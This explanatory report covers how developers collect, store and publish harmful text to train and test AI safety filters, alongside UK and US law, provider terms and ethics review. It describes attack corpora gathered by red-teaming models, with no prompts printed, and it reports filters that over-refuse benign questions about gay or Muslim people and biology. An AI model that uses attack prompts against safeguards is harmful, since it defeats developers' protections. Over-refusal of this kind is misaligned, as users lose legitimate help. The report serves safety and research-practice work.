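# Producing, storing and publishing harmful text for AI safety filters

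## Why safety filters need harmful text, and whom it can hurt

A safety filter is a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that flags or blocks harmful inputs to an AI system or harmful outputs from it. Most current filters are language models. The filter checks a user's message before the main model answers it, or checks the answer before the user sees it, and the operator decides what happens to anything flagged. Developers use filters against hate speech, abuse, encouragement of self-harm, help with weapons and other harmful text. To build a filter, they need examples of the text it should catch. Someone has to collect, write or generate these examples, label them, store them and decide how much to publish, and any of these steps can hurt someone or break a law.

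### What a filter learns from

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method for building a safety classifier. Developers write a policy, gather thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text, label them under the policy and train the classifier on the result. The classifier never sees the policy, so it has to infer the rule from the examples. It learns whatever best separates the unsafe ones from the safe ones, even if the developers didn't intend it. If nearly every training message containing the word "gay" is abusive, the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of abuse, and the filter blocks a teenager who asks how to come out as gay.

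Something like this seems to have happened in commercial products. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five moderation services in 2024, using more than five million queries. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half harmless. Across the services, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" caused harmless sentences to be flagged, and people who quoted hatred in order to answer it were often blocked. The auditors could not see the training data, so the cause is an inference. But in HateXplain, one of the public datasets they tested with, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech", which suggests how the problem could arise.

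Relying on telltale words causes filters both to block harmless text (false positives) and to let harmful text through (false negatives). Perspective, a free service popular with newspapers and researchers, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences in a partly machine-written collection of veiled hate speech, but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

The usual remedy is the near-miss, a harmless example that shares its topic and vocabulary with a harmful one and differs only in intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter from the company Astroware AI, takes this further than most. Its developers generated a harmless counterpart for every narrow type of harmful request. Arson requests share words like "accelerant" and "ignition point" with questions from fire investigators, so the training data includes both. It also includes figurative violence, such as "kill it in the market". Of the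 roughly 1.26 million records, only 35% are harmful, while 48% are near-misses and 17% are ordinary requests.

The importance of the harmless side became clear in August 2026. Anthropic had launched its model Fable 5 with a filter that deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then added detailed exemptions for benign uses to the filter's rules, made new training data from the rules and retrained the filter. In its tests, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology questions, and Anthropic reports checking that it still generally triggers on harmful requests.

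OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models offer an alternative to all this labelling. They read a written policy at the moment of use and reason about whether a message breaks it, so a developer can change the rule without retraining. This only partly weakens the case for big collections of harmful text. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, and that the reasoning models are slow and expensive to run on everything. It trained the internal tool they are based on by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements, which also requires labelled examples. Developers also need harmful text to test whether a policy-reading filter works.

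### Training data, test data and attack corpora

Developers train a filter on one set of messages and test it on another. The two sets must not overlap, because a filter can score well on messages it saw in training even if it handles new ones badly. To prevent overlap, *HaloGuard 1.0* draws only on the published training portions of public benchmarks and keeps anything derived from a benchmark out of its own final test set.

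An attack prompt is an input written to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden. An attack corpus is a collection of these prompts, often stored with the model's replies. Much of this material comes from red-teaming, in which testers act as someone who wants to misuse the system. Unlike a training example, which should resemble what people really send, an attack prompt is useful if it gets past a defence. Anyone who obtains a working prompt can use it until that weakness is fixed. The stored replies may be more harmful than the prompts, since they can contain the forbidden material itself.

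A project can use an attack corpus to train a filter or to test one. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter built for speed, used 26,000 prompts for training, half of them harmful prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming collection. The harmful prompts in its 4,568-prompt test set came from three other collections that the classifiers never saw in training, which makes the test a sensible check of whether the filter can handle unfamiliar attacks. The harmless prompts in both training and testing came from a general set of factual questions, requests for coding help or personal advice, and the like, so the test shows little about how the filter handles harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

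*XSTest* (2023) has 250 handwritten safe prompts that an overcautious model might refuse, and 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, a question about how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, becomes one about killing a person. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered every prompt would get a perfect score.

### Distressing, hazardous and unlawful text

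People in the field tend to call all of this material "harmful text". The phrase covers three different problems, and a precaution that solves one may do nothing for the others.

Distressing text can hurt the person who reads or writes it. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) opens with a composite scenario built from documented cases. An online worker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages sent to a suicide hotline. The worker finishes the job, then writes to say that it triggered symptoms of post-traumatic stress and days of lost sleep, and that they would have stayed away if warned. This danger falls mainly on people inside the project, so the precautions are meant to protect them: warnings, a real choice to refuse, limits on exposure, and support afterwards.

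A good self-harm filter should probably let many of those hotline messages through, since a message asking for help is the harmless near-miss to one encouraging suicide. Reading four hundred messages labeled "harmless" can still be distressing, because the label only describes what the filter should do with them. The distressing share of a dataset can therefore be much larger than the harmful share.

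Hazardous text could help someone do serious damage, but it is often dull to read. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), Ortutay reported that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that bear on how it spreads and evades immunity. An annotator, the person who labels such examples, could read a document like that without being upset. The people at risk are outside the project, so content warnings and counselling don't protect them. Protecting them means controlling who can open the file and whether it can be shared outside the organisation, and asking whether the project needs the working details at all. Annotators, who need protection from distressing text, can add to the risk when the text is hazardous, because each additional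 reader is one more person who has the information.

Unlawful text is text that it may be a crime to make, possess or share, whatever the purpose. In the United Kingdom, according to a government policy paper, a 2015 law made it an offence to possess "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". Possessing a written guide of that kind is unlawful even if nobody in the project ever opens it. Encrypting the file or having an employer's support does not make it lawful, so the project has to keep such text out or get legal authority before receiving it. The law can also change, so a file that was lawful when a project collected it may later become unlawful. The factsheet on the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists an update that extends the same offence to cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

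One item can belong to all three kinds. In March 2019 a gunman murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and left a 74-page manifesto online. The Classification Office's *Notice of Decision Under Section 38(1)* explains why the country's censor banned it. The text is distressing because it dehumanises migrants and Muslims and argues for killing their children. It is also mildly hazardous, as the office found brief references to explosives and a rationale for choosing targets, including specific places in New Zealand. The ban made it an offence in New Zealand to possess or distribute a copy.

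Hatred alone would not have been enough to ban the document. In the Classification Office's *Christchurch Mosque Attacks classification information* (2019), Chief Censor David Shanks distinguished hate speech, which is legal to express in New Zealand, from a publication constructed to inspire further murder. Researchers and journalists could apply for exemptions. According to a list released by the Classification Office (2022), one exemption allowed electronic copies only in remote storage with two-factor login and paper copies only in an office safe. Such rules deal with the legal problem and limit the document's spread, but they do not protect the person who has to read it.

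### Type of harm, sought or unsought, and who is affected

A project that scrapes extremist forums for hate speech might pick up passages of that manifesto without looking for them. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes the difference between harmful text that researchers look for and harmful text they collect by accident. The paper provides the best-known framework for harmful text in research. NLP is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The framework sorts harms along three axes.

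One axis is the type of harm, such as hate speech, misinformation or racial stereotypes. Kirk and colleagues hold that no list of these harms can be complete, and they stress that people disagree about what belongs on it. They cite a finding that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. This is a practical problem for filters, which learn from annotators' judgements.

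Another distinction is whether the researchers sought the harmful text. A team training a hate-speech classifier seeks it, while a team building a tool to label nouns and verbs may come across it in text scraped from the web. Harmful content is more concentrated in sought text, so each page is riskier, but researchers can prepare for it in a way they can't for text they come across by accident. Filter projects can encounter both kinds. For example, a team may collect a forum post as hate speech and find bomb-making advice in it that nobody had planned for.

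The remaining axis is who is affected, and Kirk and colleagues name the people represented in the data, the people who work with it, and the people who read or review the research. A group represented in the data can be harmed when it appears mostly as the target of slurs, or when its ordinary life is missing. The 85% figure for HateXplain is a fair illustration of both. Kirk and colleagues also give advice on handling such text and a reporting checklist, HarmCheck.

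The framework works well for distressing text but covers the other two kinds in much less detail. Kirk and colleagues remark that child abuse and terrorism material would probably need further safeguards, but they do not elaborate. They also state that they do not comment on harm done later by models trained on the data. That is a reasonable limit for a paper about research practice, but much of the harm that matters for a safety filter happens later, when the filter blocks someone's reclaimed slur or lets a harmful message reach someone. Their three groups also have no obvious place for a stranger injured with the help of a leaked weapons document. Anyone using the axes for a filter project should add people who have no part in the research.

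### A project of 30,000 messages

In an invented example, a university group and a company want to build a filter covering hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and weapons instructions, and they need 30,000 labelled messages. That size is realistic, as *Reflex-Guard* used 30,568 prompts in all. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists the training-set sizes of existing filters, including 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma, 13,997 for Meta's first Llama Guard, 86,759 for WildGuard and 1.91 million for PolyGuard.

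If the partners copied HaloGuard's proportions, they would need about 10,500 harmful messages, 14,400 near-misses and 5,100 ordinary ones. An even split would give each of the three topics 3,500 harmful messages, some of which the partners must hold back for testing. The hate speech and self-harm messages will mostly be distressing, and some may be illegal, depending on the country. The weapons messages could endanger many people, though few will find them upsetting.

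For weapons, the danger of the training text depends largely on whether the filter reads users' requests or the model's replies. A filter that reads only requests, as HaloGuard does, can learn from questions, and a question about how to make a weapon is far less dangerous than a correct answer. A filter that reads replies needs examples of replies. The partners should decide what the filter will read before anyone writes examples, because that determines whether they have to hold hazardous text at all and, if so, how much working detail it needs.

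Teams building safety filters need to consider the law first, because possessing some kinds of text is itself an offence, and deleting the text later does not undo it. Then they need approval from an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people, before they recruit anyone. Next they choose sources, such as real posts, paid writers or synthetic data (examples that a model writes), and the choice may differ by topic. They have to work out how reading and writing the text will affect their annotators and red-teamers, and have protection in place before the first batch goes out. They must also decide who can open the files and when to delete them.

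Publication is the last stage, when the partners decide whether to release any attack prompts from testing, who may have the dataset and on what terms, and which examples to print in a paper. But they need to think about some of this earlier. If the consent form promised the paid writers that their messages would stay inside the project, the partners cannot release the dataset two years later, however good their reasons for sharing it.

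## What the law allows a project to make and keep

Criminal law on harmful text mostly targets acts, such as making, possessing or sending a file. A person's reason for the act matters only where the law makes it part of the offence or a defence. Offences of encouraging suicide or stirring up hatred usually depend on what the speaker intends or is likely to cause, so a filter project can keep most text of that kind. This does not hold for CSAM, and the rules on weapons instructions vary by country.

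### Why a good purpose is often no defence

In 2000 the High Court in London heard the case of a university lecturer who said he had collected indecent photographs of children for academic research. The judges in *Atkins v DPP* accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason for possessing such photographs. But Parliament had allowed that defence only for possessing and distributing them, not for making them, and the judges held that deliberately saving a copy from the internet counts as making one. The same year, an American appeals court upheld the conviction of a radio journalist who said he had traded abuse images online while researching a story.

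The law is strict about photographs of child abuse because every copy continues the harm to the child in it, whoever holds the copy. Also, if claiming a research purpose were a sufficient defence, people who trade the images would all claim one. These reasons are weaker for text that depicts no real child, and lawmakers have generally left such text alone or given the people who hold it wider defences. Lawmakers can also write explicit exceptions, as in Germany, which bans the distribution of Nazi propaganda but exempts art, research and teaching.

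### Image generators

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April 2026, creates a new offence concerning "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generators". Under the Act, a person commits the offence by making or adapting a thing for use in creating abuse images or facilitating their creation, or by possessing or supplying such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Managers who consent to the offence are guilty along with their company. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence also covers what UK nationals and UK companies do abroad, so renting a foreign server would not avoid liability.

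The statute's wording would cover a safety team that tuned a model to produce abuse images in order to test a filter on them, and courts apply that wording rather than the UK government's factsheet. In the factsheet, the government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because its targets are offenders who tune models to produce abuse images. An ordinary image model isn't made for that use.

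This definition covers only tools for making images, so a language model that writes sexual stories about children is not a CSA image-generator. The tool itself can be text, however, because the Act defines a "thing" to include "information in electronic form". A collection of attack prompts written to get abuse images out of an image model might therefore qualify. The offence is too new for the courts to have settled this, and a project that builds text filters has little reason to risk prosecution over it.

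The Act gives a defence to anyone who proves they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and separate defences to the intelligence services and the media regulator Ofcom. A filter team could try the crime-prevention defence, but it would cover only the generator. The images it produced would fall under the Protection of Children Act 1978, where the matching defence requires the accused to show that making the image was necessary.

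### Written guides to abuse

The 2015 law against possessing guides to child abuse, or "paedophile manuals", counts meeting a child after sexual grooming as abuse. Possessing advice on how to groom a child can therefore be illegal even if the advice contains no images.

The 2015 offence mostly didn't cover advice on making AI-generated abuse images, because its definition left out pseudo-photographs (computer-made images that look like photographs). The UK government says that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a guide to producing such images with a mainstream model in March 2023. The 2026 Act closes that gap by extending the offence to guidance about "creating CSA images", and it gives Scotland its own version of the offence, with a maximum sentence of three years.

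The accused has a defence here if they prove any of three things: that they had a legitimate reason for having the item, that they had not read it and had no reason to suspect what it contained, or that someone sent it unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. These defences would help a team that picked up one guide in a scrape of ordinary websites. A team that scraped a forum known for sharing such guides would struggle to prove it had no reason to suspect what it collected. A team that collected guides on purpose, as training examples, would have to persuade a court that it needed them, even though a filter can often learn from requests for such advice instead.

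### A defence for testers, still on paper

To find out whether a model will produce this material, red-teamers have to ask for it, and if the model complies, they may have committed an offence by making or keeping the result. The Home Office (2025) conceded in its *Delegated powers memorandum* that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. As a result, developers can't identify when their safeguards fail or check that a fix has worked.

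The Act lets a minister make regulations that create defences for authorised testers, and the minister then decides whom to authorise. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not the individual authorisations. The regulations can let the minister charge fees, set conditions and withdraw authorisation, and can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

An earlier version of the bill let ministers authorise tests only to investigate image generators. The final version covers any kind of technology and a long list of offences. Several of these apply to text, including possessing a paedophile manual, publishing an obscene article, and sending indecent messages over a public network. If ministers use the power fully, an authorised tester could ask a chatbot for advice on grooming and lawfully keep the answer.

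Nobody appears to have this protection yet. The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but ministers do not seem to have used it. The generator offence and the wider manuals offence also had no start date in the official text of 25 August 2026. Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* listed offences on child abduction and pornography that had just come into force, but not the generator offence or the manuals change. In the meantime, the older laws against making and possessing abuse images, including AI-generated ones, apply.

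Since 6 November 2026, the pornography offences in that batch have made it a crime in England and Wales to possess realistic pornographic images of strangulation, among other things, but they do not cover written descriptions. The UK government warned people who already held such images to delete them before that date, because possession lasts as long as someone keeps the file, and a file in a cloud account can count. Having a legitimate reason is a defence, but a project with old image data shouldn't assume that it has one.

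Even with regulations in place, the testing defence would do little to protect a team that trains filters. It covers tests of whether a technology was made to create prohibited material, or can be used to create it. Collecting prohibited material to train a classifier is a different activity, and a classifier doesn't create anything. The Act also covers acts done "in connection with" testing. A lawyer might argue that this includes some training data, but relying on that argument to keep illegal files would be rash. The list of offences also omits the Terrorism Act 2000, which is more relevant to weapons instructions.

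### Information useful to terrorists

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors don't have to show that the accused had any terrorist aim.

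In 2008, the Court of Appeal narrowed the offence in *R v K* by holding that the information must give practical assistance, not merely encourage terrorism. Section 58 therefore doesn't cover most hate speech, including most extremist hate speech, but it clearly covers a working recipe for explosives. A message that only asks for the recipe normally contains nothing that would help a terrorist, so section 58 doesn't normally cover it.

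A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and since 2019 the Act has listed academic research and journalism as examples. Once the accused produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defences for abuse manuals and image generators are less generous because the accused must prove them. But the excuse must be objectively reasonable. In 2009 the House of Lords rejected the excuse of a prisoner who had collected such material to provoke the prison staff.

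In the invented project, the university researchers are in a better position than the company's engineers. "Academic research" does not obviously describe building a product, so the engineers would have to argue that making a safety filter is a reasonable excuse in its own right. They would probably succeed, but few people would want to take that risk when they could face a 15-year sentence. Each annotator would also need an excuse, because opening a recipe in a web-based labelling tool is viewing it online.

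Police can still arrest a researcher who would have a defence in court. In 2008 they arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a postgraduate student at the University of Nottingham who had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from an American government website for his research. They released him without charge after about a week, and the force later paid him £20,000. A dated record of what the project holds and why, along with any university approval for security-sensitive material, would at least give investigators something to check on the first day.

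### Testing in the United States

American federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so text falls outside the definition. The definition includes computer-made images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and images altered to show an identifiable child. People who possess fewer than three images have a defence if they promptly destroy or report them without showing them to anyone else. This can protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but it would not help a testing programme that may produce hundreds.

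In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene, wholly AI-generated images at home, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material. The judge let charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead. The ruling offers a company little protection, since its servers are not a private home and it can't rule out that an output will resemble a real child. US and British law differ widely on the issue, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines the difference and what it means for investigators.

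Text about child abuse can still be criminal in the United States if it is obscene. Federal prosecutors have won convictions over written stories online, including one against a Texas man who ran a website of stories about the sexual abuse of children. Material is obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious scientific value, so researchers would have an argument for their dataset that the operator of a story website lacks. A project on hate speech, self-harm and weapons does not need to rely on that argument.

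The law is much looser for the project's actual topics. The First Amendment protects most hate speech. Federal law punishes teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. The same file of explosives recipes could therefore be lawful on the university's server in California and require a reasonable excuse on the company's server in London. (Nuclear weapons are an exception, because some design information is legally restricted.)

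Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, has argued for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect developers from prosecution when they test their models for CSAM in good faith. Without one, the law discourages the tests that would show whether a model's safeguards work. A cautious firm doesn't run them, and then learns about failures from what users produce.

A safe harbour might shelter careless firms. A company could release a model that readily produces abuse images, then point to its tests as proof of good faith, or describe whatever it was storing as test results. The law could prevent much of this by protecting only the test itself, requiring strict control and prompt destruction of the output, and leaving the company fully liable for the product it releases. The British scheme would also require approval in advance, and the Home Office wanted the power to prosecute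 authorised testers because it foresaw that some might break the conditions of their approval. Advance approval could exclude small university groups, which may not be able to afford the fees and lawyers that large companies can, even though outsiders often find what a company has missed.

In 2025 U.S. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images. That would help a developer who has collected such images by accident, but not a tester who deliberately tries to produce them. Most states also have laws against AI-generated abuse images, so a federal safe harbour that did not bind the states would leave testers open to state charges. A project should assume that it is not exempt unless a lawyer can point to exemptions in both federal and state law.

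### Testing without making anything unlawful

Testers can learn a good deal without producing anything illegal. If an image model can draw both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, it may well be able to combine the two. A tester can check each ability separately without requesting the combination. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse that combination, but it shows which models need attention. An audit by MIT and the child-protection organisation Thorn in July 2026 also avoided making unlawful output.

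Filters are easier to test than generators. A team can send a filter a request and record whether the filter blocks it. No model that could answer the request needs to be connected, so the test produces only a score.

Researchers can find known abuse images in a dataset by comparing the files' digital fingerprints with lists of fingerprints from images already identified as abuse. David Thiel of Stanford did this in 2023 with LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to billions of images, and worked with a Canadian child-protection organisation to verify suspected matches. They confirmed more than a thousand abuse images without Thiel having to look through the dataset. Fingerprints are less useful for text, because changing a few words can prevent a match.

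### What model providers permit

A project that uses a company's model to write examples, or that attacks the model to collect its failures, also has to follow the provider's terms of use. Breaking them is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which can end a project if its pipeline depends on that model.

AI providers' terms commonly forbid users to generate harmful content or get around safeguards, which, read literally, covers most red-teaming. They also commonly forbid users to train competing models on the output, and it is debatable whether a safety filter competes with a chatbot. OpenAI's business terms have included an exception for classifiers that the customer does not distribute or sell. The university could train a filter for its own research under such an exception, but the company couldn't sell the same filter. Terms change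 often, so the partners should keep a copy of the version they agreed to, and get written permission if they plan to release the filter or the data.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that the threat of suspension or legal action was deterring independent safety research, and they asked providers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a provider promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for disclosing weaknesses. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects their accounts, for example by letting universities vet researchers in advance or by offering a proper appeal after a suspension. The technical commitment probably matters more day to day, since automated systems can close an account long before a company lawyer reviews the case.

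OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to find ways around their safeguards, including those against biological weapons, but some of these programmes admit only approved applicants and bind them to secrecy. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. These arrangements protect people who look for weaknesses, but don't necessarily let them keep the model's replies as training data. A provider can waive only its own claims, so a prosecutor could still bring charges if a reply is an abuse manual or a bomb recipe.

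Users who download and run open-weight models themselves do not risk having a provider close their account, but they are still bound by the model's licence and the criminal law.

### Sorting the 30,000 messages

The partners should follow the stricter country's rules for any file they share. If one partner is British and the other American, their material falls roughly into the following categories.

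| Treatment | Text | Images and image tools |
|---|---|---|
| Free to handle inside the project | Hate speech; encouragement of self-harm; harmless near-misses; requests for weapons instructions that contain no working details | None needed |
| Handle only with authority | Working weapons instructions; extremist documents that include practical advice; model replies containing either | Old datasets that may contain unlawful images, which a specialist should screen |
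| Do not make or seek out | Guides to abusing children or making abuse images; sexual stories about children | Abuse images, real or artificial; models or prompts designed to produce them |

"Free to handle" means only that keeping the text is not a crime. Privacy law still applies to real users' messages, and publishing the text can be a crime. In Britain, for instance, it is an offence to publish threatening or abusive material that is likely to stir up racial hatred, even if keeping the same material in a research file is not.

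For the weapons instructions, "authority" should include a lawyer's written opinion that the partners' reason for holding the text meets the section 58 defence, not just a manager's approval. The partners should also name the people it covers. Building a filter that reads only requests would be simpler, and would move nearly all of the weapons messages into the first row.

A project needs a plan in case its scraped data contains material of the kind in the last row. An annotator who finds suspected abuse material should stop, leave the file where it is and call the one person the project has named to deal with it, who then contacts the police or the national reporting body. Nobody should forward the file to a colleague for a second opinion, because sending it may be a further offence.

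## Review by ethics boards, conferences and companies

A project can comply with criminal law and still hurt its annotators or help someone build a weapon. Ethics boards, conferences and companies all review research for such harms. An ethics board reads the plan before work starts and can forbid the work. Conference reviewers read the finished paper and can at most reject it. A company's reviewers can step in at any stage, but they answer to managers who may want to release the product.

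### Whether annotators are human subjects

American ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), work under the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with people. The rule binds institutions that take federal research money, and nearly all American universities also apply it to their other research. A board can approve a study, require changes, reject it, or suspend it after it starts, and university officials cannot overrule a rejection.

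Boards have these powers only over research on "human subjects". Under the rule, a human subject is a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information. The researcher must either interact with the person to get the information and then use or study it, or obtain private information that identifies the person. An annotator who labels 500 messages interacts with the researchers and gives them information they use, but people disagree over whether that information is about the annotator.

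Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Fair Pay* that collecting labels or text from online workers can require ethics board review. Someone who marks a message as hate speech may reveal their politics, and someone who writes messages for a dataset reveals more. Platforms also pass on data that the researchers never requested, such as how long each task took. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each worker has a permanent ID, and a web search for it could lead to the worker's product reviews and, through them, to their identity. A researcher who obtains these IDs therefore holds identifying information and needs to submit the study to the board.

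Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that data can come *from* a worker without being *about* the worker. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. Hiring someone else for the same task doesn't change the kind of activity, so the worker is an extra member of the research team. Otherwise, every scientist who hands data to a colleague would be a human subject, which is absurd. Workers do become subjects when the findings are about them, for example when researchers randomly give them different instructions and compare the results.

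Kaushik and colleagues cite the earlier paper as treating all crowdwork as human-subjects research, but the two papers are closer than that suggests. Shmueli and colleagues call crowdwork a grey area and warn that requiring approval for all of it could put universities at a disadvantage against companies. Ethics boards also disagree about what counts as human-subjects research. Whittier College's guidance suggests that questions about things or policies may fall outside the definition, while Loyola University's covers any published data that researchers gather by interacting with people.

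Kaushik and colleagues' reading of the regulation is more convincing, but it has little bearing on whether the work is safe. Reading a hundred descriptions of suicide is just as distressing when the labels reveal nothing about the reader. Kaushik and colleagues accept this, and want employment and workplace-safety law to protect workers who aren't research subjects. But platforms usually treat crowdworkers as independent contractors, and much of that law covers only employees.

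Annotators' own attitudes affect what they label as hate speech, so a careful team records who its annotators are and studies how they disagree. Studying annotators this way makes them human subjects under either interpretation of the term, as does surveying them about how the work has affected them.

Some safety researchers interpret ethics review requirements narrowly. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of models that judge whether text breaks a safety policy, used hired annotators to rate rewritten policies and the clarity of benchmark items. The paper answered "not applicable" to a conference checklist question about ethics approval because the researchers' institution did not require review for this kind of annotation.

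Shmueli and colleagues expect most annotation in language processing to be exempt from full review, but researchers have to apply for the exemption, and the ethics board or a designated official decides. Annotating hate speech may not qualify. One of the likelier exemptions covers "benign" interventions, and the regulations exclude anything that researchers have reason to think participants will find offensive. Studies with minimal risk, meaning no more than people face in daily life, can get a quicker review, but reading disturbing text for hours may exceed that level.

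Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team collects data from workers, studies only the text, and releases the data with the workers' names removed. A second team then uses that data to study the workers. The two teams may not need approval, although a single team doing both would. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of a project that paid people to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies and sorted the offensive language into types. Someone could later use such data to work out which workers were best at which kind of abuse. The proposed remedies are to extend the Common Rule to the release of data and to have boards review linked studies together.

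A university and a company can divide a study in much the same way. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether their moods would change. Cornell University's board decided that the work of Cornell's researcher needed no review because Facebook had run the experiment and the researcher saw only the results. If the company in the 30,000-message project hires the annotators and sends the university anonymous labels, the university's board could reach the same conclusion.

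### How often researchers seek approval

In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) searched language-processing papers for mentions of ethics boards and consent forms. Fewer than 0.8% of the papers since 2006 had sought approval, and fewer than 1.3% of those since 2016. Many of these papers involved no annotators or participants, so the figures overstate how often researchers neglected ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at papers that used crowdworkers. Of the 703 such papers they found from 2015 to 2020, only 14 (2%) mentioned approval or an exemption.

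Of 58 papers that Santy and colleagues read closely, 24 had ethics approval for collecting data and 20 for annotation, but only seven had it for scraping and one for reusing an existing dataset. Filter projects often scrape data and reuse datasets. Only one of 841 papers by company researchers mentioned an ethics board, compared with 52 of 7,730 from universities, although companies may handle annotation separately and leave the approval out of the paper.

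Newer figures are higher but vary between conferences. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to check papers that had collected data from people and appeared at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. Of the NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022, 53.6% mentioned independent ethical review, compared with only 9.9% of the AAAI papers from 2021 to 2023. NeurIPS asks authors about ethics approval in its checklist, which may explain some of the difference. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that reporting had improved, but that many papers still omitted annotators' pay and training, which an ethics board would want to know.

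### Harm to people outside the project

American ethics boards have to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This keeps board members from blocking research because they dislike where its conclusions might lead. It also lets a board approve a collection of weapons instructions after checking that the annotators gave consent and will be paid fairly, without considering how other people could misuse the instructions.

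SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on research protections, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also try to reduce risks to people who are not subjects but whom the research endangers. This could cover theft of the weapons file, since the harm would come from how the project stored its data, not from anyone applying its findings. The recommendation is harder to apply to a dataset that the project publishes and a stranger misuses years later. Boards may also lack the knowledge to judge such risks. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021), which proposed a checklist for using data responsibly, notes that some boards lack the expertise even to check legal compliance.

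Funders can ask about misuse earlier than anyone else, but they often don't. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), several large funders require applicants to describe their project's impact, but word the question so that applicants have little reason to mention harm. Stanford University built its Ethics and Society Review to improve on this. *ESR* (2021), written by the people who ran the scheme, describes how it works. Applicants to one of the university's AI funding programmes write a statement about the risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responds, and the university holds back the grant until the applicants complete the process.

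In its first year the Stanford panel reviewed 41 proposals, and misuse was among the problems it raised most often. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. These are opinions from people who needed the panel's approval to get funding, so they don't show that the projects became safer. But they suggest that researchers will tolerate questions about misuse if asked while the plan can still change.

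Biologists have dealt with this problem for longer. In December 2011, US government advisers asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. By then the scientists had finished the experiments. The advisers dropped their objection after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

In 2012 the US government introduced a policy on dual-use research, which could be used for harm as well as good. Under the policy and its successors, researchers who receive federal money must say whether they will work with certain dangerous biological agents in ways that could, for instance, make a disease more contagious. A committee at their institution then weighs the risks and drafts a plan to reduce them, which the funder must approve. The plan can include limits on publication. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace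 the latest version of the policy.

This committee considers the question an ethics board is told to ignore. But its mandatory review covers laboratory work, so a project that only writes or collects text about pathogens would normally fall outside it. The 2024 version also encouraged institutions to review some computer models for biological design, but did not require it.

British universities have a procedure for handling dangerous documents, mainly to protect researchers from arrest. Universities UK's *Oversight of security-sensitive research material in UK universities* (2012) recommends that researchers declare such material through the ethics process and keep it in a supervised store. If IT staff or the police ask about a file, an ethics officer can quickly confirm that it belongs to a registered project.

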